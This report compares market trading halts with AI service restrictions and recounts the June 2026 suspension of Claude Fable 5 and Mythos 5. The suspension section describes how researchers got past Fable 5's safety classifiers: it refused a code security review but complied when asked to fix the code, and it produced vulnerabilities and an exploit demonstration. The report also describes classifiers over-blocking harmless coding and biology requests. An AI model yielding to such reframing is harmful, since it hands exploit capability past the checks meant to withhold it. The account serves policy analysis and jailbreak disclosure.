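In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt, and they know what the asset is worth. Ackert and colleagues ran nine markets with eight traders each, nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech who had taken or were taking a finance course. The students earned an average of about $30 for two hours. They traded certificates that paid dividends averaging $5 in each of three periods, so a new certificate was worth about $15. In the second period, two of the eight traders knew more than the others about the coming dividends.

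Three markets had no halts. In three others, a halt stopped trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it closed the market for the rest of the three-minute period. After each trade, the experimenters checked how far the price had moved from a reference price. If it had moved by more than 5%, they drew a card to decide whether to halt trading. The chance of a halt was 50%, rising to 90% for moves of 10% or more.

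The threat of closure made students trade faster, at about 2.6 trades per minute of open trading compared with 1.9 in the other markets. Some of this gap might have arisen without any rushing, if trading was always busiest at the start of a period and closures cut off the quiet end. But the students' comments suggest they did rush. One wrote that the "possibility of interruption made me aggressive". No student facing a 30-second halt reported trading earlier because of it, and several said the pause gave them time to think. This fits the worked example, in which a short halt causes less of a rush.

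The faster trading did not clearly make prices less accurate. By the end of the second period, the price was consistent with what the two informed traders knew in 17 of 18 cases without halts, 14 with short halts and 12 with closures. These differences could be due to chance, but with so few cases the test could also have missed a real effect. Ackert and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Coursey and Dyl, in which suspending trading reduced efficiency more than limiting how far prices could move.

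*Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) reports a second experiment, in which short halts did more harm than closures. It again used nine markets of eight students, but this time each period had a 50% chance that two traders knew the dividend, and the others could not tell whether anyone did. When nobody knew it, the price should have stayed near $5.

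In the later periods of this kind, 52% of trades in the markets with 30-second halts were at least 10% away from $5, compared with 11% in the markets with closures and 5% in those without halts. After most of the short halts, the price moved further from $5 or stayed about where it was. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave traders time to dwell on irrelevant details and convince themselves that someone knew something. The difference in average errors between the three rules, measured across whole markets and all periods, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Unlike their first experiment, this one showed no significant sign that students rushed to trade.

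The students in these experiments received little outside information while trading was stopped, but in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018), news kept arriving during the halt. Eighty undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 55 short rounds in groups of four. Each student started a round with one asset and only had to decide when, if ever, to sell it. The first to sell received 8 points, the next 6, then 4 and 2. Each round ended at a random moment. In half of the rounds, on average, every asset still held then paid 20 points, while in the others the remaining holders had to sell at the remaining prices.

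The group did best if everyone held on, because early sellers gave up the chance of 20 points. But each student had a reason to sell before the others. If a forced sale has probability *q* and all four students hold on, each gets 20 points with probability 1 − *q* and an average of 5 points with probability *q*. The expected payoff from holding on equals the 8 points for selling first when *q* is 80%. A student who expects to be last in line would get only 2 points in a forced sale, and should sell first once *q* passes 67%. Below 67%, no student who cares only about the average payoff should sell.

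Every four seconds, the students saw a signal about how the round would end. In some sessions the signals were right 67.5% of the time, and in others only 53%. Some sessions also had a halt rule that froze the market for ten seconds, while signals kept coming, if a student tried to sell within three seconds of another's sale.

Without the halt rule, the students sold too early, perhaps because they disliked risk. On average, the first sale in a round came when the chance of a forced sale was only 58% with good signals and 52% with poor ones. With good signals, the halt rule raised groups' earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the maximum payoff. With poor signals, it lowered them by 5.6 points, and the first sale came about three seconds earlier than without the rule. In the second half of the rounds, the gain remained but the loss shrank, perhaps because the students had learned not to rush.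 The remaining loss of about 2.4 points could be due to chance.

A pause can also concentrate sales. In one round, bad signals during the freeze pushed the chance of a forced sale above 95%, and two students sold as soon as the market reopened. They were right to sell, but without a halt the sales would probably have been more spread out.

Together with Greenwald and Stein's argument, these results suggest that an AI operator should plan what it will learn during a pause and what it will tell users. Tests of the suspect model could serve as the good signals. If the operator gives no explanation, users may assume that someone knows of a danger, as the students seem to have done in the second Ackert experiment.

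The experiments are better evidence that an effect is possible than of how large it would be on a real exchange. The students played for small sums, and each trader made up an eighth or a quarter of the market. Halts were far more common than in real life. In the first Ackert experiment, the markets that faced closure were open for only 88 of 180 seconds on average. Professional traders have more experience, but many trade with borrowed money and may have to sell when prices fall, whatever they think of the asset. The students had no such debts and no second market to turn to when the first one stopped.

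## What happened in real markets when trading was halted

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four of eight trading days, and each fall stopped the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. These halts involved professional traders, borrowed money and real panic, unlike those in the laboratory markets.

### Four halts in March 2020

The main account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request. The percentages below are falls from the previous day's close.

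| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, with advisers from six investment and trading firms, so it was judging a rule that its own members run. It concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with a halt near the opening, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as an ordinary opening in January, so buyers had not disappeared.

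The prices that buyers and sellers offered also swung less once trading resumed. For exchange-traded funds and similar products, the swings shrank almost to their January level. For other shares, they shrank only to the level of other turbulent days that spring, although the report's conclusions give the January level for both groups. Some of this calming would probably have happened without the halts, because trading tends to be most volatile just after the opening and three of the four halts began within the first six minutes.

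A separate analysis of trades and quotes around the four halts also found that, on average, prices steadied, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased afterwards. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that the halts made stocks more volatile immediately after trading resumed. They also widened the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept, which makes immediate trades more expensive. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen most.

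The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. It can therefore contradict the exchanges even if both are right about what they measured. Suppose a measure of volatility is 10 just before a halt and 7 just after trading reopens, while in a comparable market without a halt it falls from 10 to 5 over the same time. Volatility fell by 3 points across the halt, but was 2 points higher than it would have been without one. If both markets are at 4 an hour later, the halt had no lasting effect on volatility.

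The extra buying is consistent with what Greenwald and Stein expected, which was that a pause would bring back buyers who had been afraid of trading at an unknown price. Those buyers may still disagree about what the shares are worth in the first minutes after trading resumes, so spreads can be wide even while purchases increase.

### Whether traders rushed to sell

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about 20% because the market never came close to falling that far. On March 11 the index fell by 6.07%, then rebounded before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed, but the March 16 decline stopped at 12.18%, short of the 13% threshold. The group inferred that the thresholds had little to do with where prices settled.

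This is reasonable evidence about the 13% threshold but weak evidence about the 7% one, because a further fall after a halt doesn't rule out a rush to sell before it. Traders also had little time to rush. On three of the days, S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their 5% limit overnight, and on March 16 the stock market was open for one second before trading halted.

Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, an early assessment of the same halts, thought a magnet effect was at work because prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found the same acceleration in a study of nine halts in six countries that month. In most of the nine, however, trading volume fell and the market became more stable just before the halt, which is hard to reconcile with traders rushing to sell. Prices can also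 fall faster when buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further.

A sample of only the falls that ended in a halt makes acceleration look more typical than it is, because it leaves out days like March 11, when the fall slowed before triggering one.

### China's four-day rule

China's experience is the strongest case against market-wide halts. The CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the Chinese stock market by value, fell by 45% between June and August 2015. In December the securities regulator announced a rule that took effect on January 1, 2016. All trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

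*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes the four trading days the rule was in force. On Monday, January 4, the first of them, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On Thursday, January 7, the index reached the 5% threshold at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. It reached 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed, which closed the market after roughly 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule starting the next morning. Over the four days, the market lost more than 10% of its value.

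The narrow gap between China's two tiers is an obvious possible cause. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points stopped trading until the next day. The US thresholds of October 1997 were also close together, and the MWCB Working Group says this may have added to the selling after the first halt. Today's two lower US tiers are six points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute pause. China's thresholds would have closed the US market early on all four halt days in March 2020, including March 18, when prices recovered almost half of their loss by the close.

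Jian and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they excluded all trading after the first halt on each day. They looked for a magnet effect as prices approached the 5% threshold. They used minute-by-minute data on CSI 300 futures, covering 624 minutes under the rule and 2,700 minutes from the ten trading days before it. They checked each minute for a price jump, a sudden move too large for the previous hour's volatility to explain. Jumps occurred in 1.6% of minutes under the rule, compared with 0.48% before it, and were more than twice as large on average.

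Jian and colleagues conclude that the magnet effect took the form of sudden jumps in futures prices rather than a steady decline. Each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump by about 1.2 percentage points. As the index approached the threshold, traders increasingly wanted to trade immediately, while the number of waiting orders they could trade with stayed about the same. The chance of prices falling in the next minute did not rise, and was around 50% even in the last stretch. Volatility excluding jumps did not rise significantly either.

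They also checked an earlier period without the rule, when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, jumps were no more likely when the index was near where the threshold would have been. This supports their conclusion, but the sample under the rule contained only ten jumps, and the pattern was significant in only two of the three futures contracts they examined.

Other researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect that same week. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, find one in both the index and individual stocks. Chinese stocks also have their own daily price limits, and a few rose to their upper limit during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. This suggests that two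 layers of restriction can reinforce each other, though the evidence comes from a small group of stocks. Hao, in a 2016 study reviewed in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), used difference-in-differences and found no magnet effect.

One explanation for the two early closures is who was trading. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that in a market dominated by individual investors, the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. A rival explanation is timing. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, suggest that the regulator may have started a downward spiral by introducing publicly known thresholds when the market was already under stress.

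The market might also have fallen that week without any rule. Jian and colleagues think this unlikely, because there was no major economic news during the four days and the index rose 2% the day after the rule's suspension. However, a single day's rise is weak evidence in a market that had lost almost half its value the summer before. The rule plainly failed to steady prices, but it is still unknown how much of the fall it caused.

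### Halts in single stocks

Exchanges halt single stocks far more often than whole markets, so researchers can compare many cases. For a working paper for the EU's securities regulator, Guillaumie and colleagues collected data on 8,896 halts in European stocks and funds between April and December 2016, most of which lasted a few minutes. The researchers compared trading before and after 4,250 of these halts, leaving out those near the start or end of the day and those that followed one another within ten minutes.

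Volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before it, but the drop was not significant in the first two minutes. Spreads widened by about 0.03% of the share price in the first two minutes and by less than 0.01% over the full ten. In March 2020, trading was also most difficult just after the reopening.

On June 24, 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, exchanges halted trading about 1,250 times. More than half of the halts came within ten minutes of another in the same stock. After such a series of halts, volatility was much lower than before it began, and spreads were narrower by about 0.6% of the share price. These figures may overstate how well repeated halts work in a crisis. The study counts a series as over only when ten minutes pass without another halt, so some calm at the end is part of the definition.

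Comparing a stock's volatility before and after a halt can make the halt look more calming than it was, because exchanges halt a stock when its price is moving unusually fast, and unusual movement tends to subside by itself. Comparing halted stocks with other stocks can make halts look less effective than they were, because the news that caused the halt may keep the halted stocks volatile.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found a way around this at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exchange sets its thresholds in yen, in steps that depend on the share price, so the threshold is about 1.5% away for some stocks and 3% for others. If news moves the shares of two similar companies by 2%, one may pause and the other keep trading just because their share prices differ. The study covers the 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021 and concentrates on the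 morning opening, when about 9% of stocks paused on an average day.

In a simple comparison, the stocks that had paused were more volatile afterwards. But when Kasahara and Yamada used the distance to the threshold to isolate the effect of the pause, they found that it lowered volatility over the next half-hour by about 31% and narrowed spreads by about 0.08% of the share price. Order records show that this happened because traders used the pause to place new orders against the direction of the price move, on terms attractive enough to reverse about 14% of the initial move by the time trading began. The benefit was greatest for stocks that people trade less often. It was smaller for volatile stocks that had recently lost value, especially in broad downturns, which worry regulators most.

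Nasdaq's pauses seem to have worked less well. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared price moves under the rules US exchanges introduced after the 2010 flash crash with similar earlier moves. Pauses helped investors work out a price during the break, but afterwards volatility was higher and trading more expensive. Kasahara and Yamada object that other things changed between the two periods, such as the amount of high-speed automated trading. The rules also differ. A US pause lasts at least five minutes, while a Tokyo pause can end as soon as buy and sell orders match within the permitted range, and half of Tokyo's pauses end within three minutes.

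The two studies also measure different effects. Hautsch and Horvath find that a halt rule changes how people trade even before a pause occurs. The Tokyo study compares stocks that all trade under the same rule, so it can't detect harm the rule does to all of them. A pause could therefore help once prices are moving fast, even if the market would be calmer without the rule.

One study suggests that simply having a halt rule can help. US regulators introduced single-stock halts for one group of stocks at a time, so Brogaard and Roshak, whose work Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, could compare stocks that already had the rule with stocks still waiting for it. Extreme price moves were rarer and milder under the rule, apparently because well-informed traders held back near the threshold to avoid a halt.

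Counting the studies does not settle whether trading halts have a magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 tests, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most concern daily price limits on single stocks or futures, and 12 of the tests used only end-of-day prices, which can't show a rush in the last few minutes. Only three appear to be about market-wide halts. One found that traders in New York cancelled many buy orders in the nine minutes before a threshold in October 1997. The other two, by Wong and by Hao, contradict each other about China.

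Researchers mostly can't use the better research designs to study market-wide halts, because every stock stops at once. They have to compare the halt with other days, other countries or a period before the rule, none of which shows how the same crash would have gone without the halt. The evidence on single-stock halts is stronger, but it comes mainly from ordinary days on which one company had news.

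### How far the evidence applies to AI

The calming effect in Tokyo depended on buyers coming forward when others wanted to sell. No opposite request can offset a request for a pathogen design, so the 31% fall in volatility cannot be used to estimate how much harm an AI restriction would prevent.

AI users also have more reason than investors to go elsewhere. A European exchange can halt a stock while others continue to trade it, unlike US exchanges in a market-wide halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a stock's main exchange stopped, trading almost stopped on the exchanges that stayed open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. They call this a "hidden" halt. AI users have no such reason to wait, since a competitor's answer is just as useful while the first company's model is switched off. Subrahmanyam's model of a satellite market is therefore a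 better guide to AI than the European record. A fall in dangerous requests at one company may mean they have gone to another.

Switching off an AI model does not necessarily stop the harm. After a trading halt, a new price replaces the old one, but a false story from an AI model may keep spreading after the model is suspended. Market studies judge a halt by what happens after trading reopens, but a study of an AI restriction would also have to count the harm that continued during the restriction.

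Evidence for the magnet effect applies only partly to AI systems. In a market, one trader's sale gives others a reason to sell quickly. AI customers may also hurry to send requests before an expected restriction, but one customer's early request seldom gives others a reason to hurry unless the servers are near capacity. The evidence is divided even for markets, so it is a weak reason to hide thresholds from ordinary customers. Malicious users are different because advance notice gives them time to finish what they are doing.

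The danger of placing tiers close together does apply to AI systems, because it does not depend on panic. Suppose a company moves customers to an older model when 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, and shuts the service down at 4%. If the older model normally gives unsatisfactory answers 4.5% of the time, the switch will trigger the shutdown even though the original fault has not worsened. The company should measure the two models separately, or set the shutdown threshold well above the older model's normal rate.

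The first minutes after a trading halt are difficult because traders disagree about prices. The first minutes after an AI system reopens are also likely to be difficult, because customers may send all their postponed work at once. The operator could raise usage caps in steps and wait for the backlog to clear before deciding whether the model is behaving normally.

Kodres notes that a halt can help even if nobody becomes calmer, because it gives exchanges time to process trades and clearing houses time to check whether their members can pay. Staff at an AI company could likewise use a pause to read user reports and find out which accounts or products a fault has affected. This would be of some use even if the number of dangerous requests were unchanged when the service resumed.

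The finding that applies best to AI is that simple comparisons can mislead. In Tokyo, one made trading pauses look harmful when they were helpful. An AI company that compares restricted accounts with unrestricted ones will make the same mistake, because it restricts accounts that are already causing trouble. It can avoid this more easily than an exchange can, by restricting a random half of the borderline accounts or by introducing a new limit in one region before another, as US regulators did with groups of stocks. Random assignment would suit a cap on accounts that might be sending spam, but it would be irresponsible to leave a random half of users without a filter for pathogen designs.

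## The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26, and Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

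### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers kept that ability from the public by diverting risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The vetted partners with access to Mythos 5 used it mainly to defend software and infrastructure.

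The main risk of this arrangement was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Before release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A prompt that only just got past the classifiers would then be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

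### The jailbreak and the order

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, relays security expert Katie Moussouris's account that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, in a process that took several manual steps.

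The government says it tried to avoid an order. Officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had proof, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that a way around the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon is serious. He denied that the government's actions were linked to Anthropic's separate legal dispute with the Pentagon.

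Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without giving further details. Amodei asked for more time and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Much of both sides' accounts comes from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute. In both accounts, the government asked for a withdrawal before ordering anything, and Anthropic did not agree to one.

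The government may have had a second reason. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order was a letter telling the company that it now needed a licence for certain exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that such letters do not need the multi-department review that licence applications receive. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

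### How a partial order became a total shutdown

The order allowed US citizens and lawful residents to keep using both models but barred everyone else, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for all customers. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the letter also threatened criminal penalties. This gave Anthropic a strong reason not to guess customers' nationality.

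An operator can restrict a service only by distinctions it can already detect. Anthropic could tell a request about biology from one about cooking, and a vetted partner from an ordinary subscriber, but not a French user from an American one. Forrester points out that a company able to check nationality would not have needed to suspend everyone. The analysts add that such checks would be much harder to carry out than to describe. Anthropic would have had to rely on cloud companies and business customers to check the citizenship of their own users, including each employee who used the model.

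The scope also fitted the danger poorly, because fixing code to reveal its flaws works for a user of any nationality, and Anthropic already blocked access from China. Restricting the capability would have addressed the problem more directly. For example, Anthropic could have sent all coding work to Opus 4.8 for a few days while both sides studied Amazon's report. Programmers would have lost the better model, but other users would have kept it. Published accounts of the talks mention only two options, a fix and a withdrawal, and it is not known whether the government would have accepted a third.

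Anthropic's other models remained available throughout the suspension, so customers could fall back on them. These included the model that already answered requests diverted from Fable 5.

### Whether the jailbreak added to the danger

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight models on the report's one exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

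Anthropic had a reason to find this result when testing its own defence, but people outside the company reached similar conclusions. Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, who said that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports on an open letter in which a group of security leaders wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could do the same work.

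If these results are right, the jailbreak as demonstrated gave attackers almost nothing new. They don't fully address the government's concern about what else the same weakness might expose. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, a small breach of the only barrier around a uniquely capable model is a warning, even if the first capability it exposes is commonplace. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only its safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

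To settle this, someone would have to push the technique further and see whether it led to more dangerous work. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That supports the company, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the finding. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an independent test in July in which Fable 5's safeguards also held, but Anthropic had strengthened them by then.

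### Reopening in stages

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to vetted partners |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws it from everyone | Anthropic withdraws it from everyone |
| June 26 | The ban continues | The government clears a list of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
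| July 1 | The public regains access | Listed organisations have access; talks continue on other partners |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name who would use it. The approved list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Access now depended on a person's organisation, so nobody's nationality had to be checked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

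Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's website, apps and API, then to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. At first, users on most subscription plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. This worked like the stepwise return that exchanges use after a trading halt, although Anthropic did not present it as a safety measure.

The conditions for lifting the restriction were vague. Sacks had said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols and standards, without elaborating. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. These promises may reduce the risk from later models, but they are not a test that Fable 5 had to pass. Another company in the same position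 would not know what evidence it needed to get a restriction lifted.

### The new classifier and its cost

The technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

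The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Even a low rate could matter, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose programmers send a million requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. The classifier would stop at least 99 of the 100. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would divert about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every request that uses the technique. Those harmless requests would still be answered, but by a weaker model.

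Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argues in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the restrictions burden the wrong people. Defenders find and fix flaws every day, and most organisations that need help with this work will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can turn to foreign models or ones they run themselves. If the comparison tests are right, her argument is strong for this jailbreak, because blocking it barely hinders an attacker who has GPT-5.5. Her argument is weaker for jailbreaks that unlock something no other model offers.

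Users also complained of blocked basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would refine the classifiers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does. The margin has therefore not widened with every release.

### Four criteria for the severity of a jailbreak

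The two sides had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one with four criteria when it announced the return of Fable 5, and began developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column applies these criteria to the June jailbreak, using the published evidence.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models can do the same | It speeds up even experts | Low, if the comparison tests are right |
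| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Low to medium; it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online | Low at first, higher once the press described it |

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, SecurityBrief UK reports. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned a team to watch for reports around the clock.

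An operator could use a scale like this to trigger a graduated shutdown. The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, so they could determine how much to restrict, while the other two describe how soon an attack is likely and could determine the deadline. If a jailbreak offers a large gain on one narrow task, the operator could send that task to a weaker model. If the gain is large and broad, the operator could limit the model to vetted users. When such a jailbreak is also easy and public, the operator would have hours to act instead of weeks. A jailbreak with no capability gain would lead only to a routine update, even if many people knew about it.

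The way an operator combines the scores therefore matters. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4 and the operator adds them up. A well-known trick that works everywhere but reveals nothing new would score 0 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three criteria, for a total of 12. A trick that gave experts a powerful new weapon might score 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 10, and so rank as less serious. The operator would avoid this error by requiring a capability gain before taking any severe step.

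Capability gain also shrinks as rival models improve, which makes the same jailbreak less severe, so operators would have to repeat the comparison tests. The scale doesn't specify who does the scoring, either. In June, Anthropic would presumably have scored the gain as low and Sacks as high. A shared scale would at least have shown that they disagreed about capability gain, which an independent laboratory could have tested in days.

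Someone also has to tell the operator about the jailbreak. Anthropic has since opened a channel for anyone to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* welcomes the fact that anyone can report, but notes that the channel offers no payment and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a jailbreak rating for all developers to use, based on similar criteria. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the rating to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities.

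### What the suspension did to customers and rivals

The direct damage to businesses was probably small. Forrester's analysts judged that most large companies were still testing the three-day-old models and had not built them into products, though this judgment was not based on a survey. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but did not describe any harm to them. Firms that had built on the models had to reroute work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

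Vetted defenders may have lost more, because no public model could replace Mythos 5 and they went without it for at least two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a count of the vulnerabilities left unfixed as a result, or of any attacks that the suspension prevented.

The best numbers on rival models come from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's share of the text users sent through it.

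| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

According to the analysis, the share that Anthropic lost went to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a strong and much cheaper new model, on June 16, four days after the suspension. DeepSeek and Google also lost share that month, although nobody had suspended their models.

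The launch seems to have mattered more than the suspension, judging by daily traffic. On Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM's traffic was about 50 billion tokens (pieces of words), below its usual 63 billion, though some of any users who left Anthropic because of the suspension should have reached GLM by then. Traffic jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced the new model. The suspension may have made developers more willing to try the new model, but the data can't separate the two causes.

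The size of the drop also depends on the starting week. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points measured from the week of Fable 5's release, but by 1.5 points measured from the week before. Its traffic in the last week of June was 5.6 trillion tokens, up from about 4.6 trillion before the release. So most of its customers on OpenRouter seem to have stayed and used its other models. Developers there can switch models easily, so customers elsewhere were probably even less likely to leave.

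One case is enough to prove that a partial order can turn into a total shutdown when the operator can't identify the people it covers, but not to estimate how often this would happen. The effects on customers were mild, but that is little evidence of what would happen if a model that people had relied on for a year were suspended. Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come so soon after a release, and advises companies to list every process that depends on a single model and to test a replacement in advance.

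## Other AI restrictions and their measured effects

In June 2026, a government and a company withdrew Fable 5 from its users a day after hearing of a jailbreak. By contrast, in about 80% of the incidents Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system involved.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents, which date from 2003 to 2026. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

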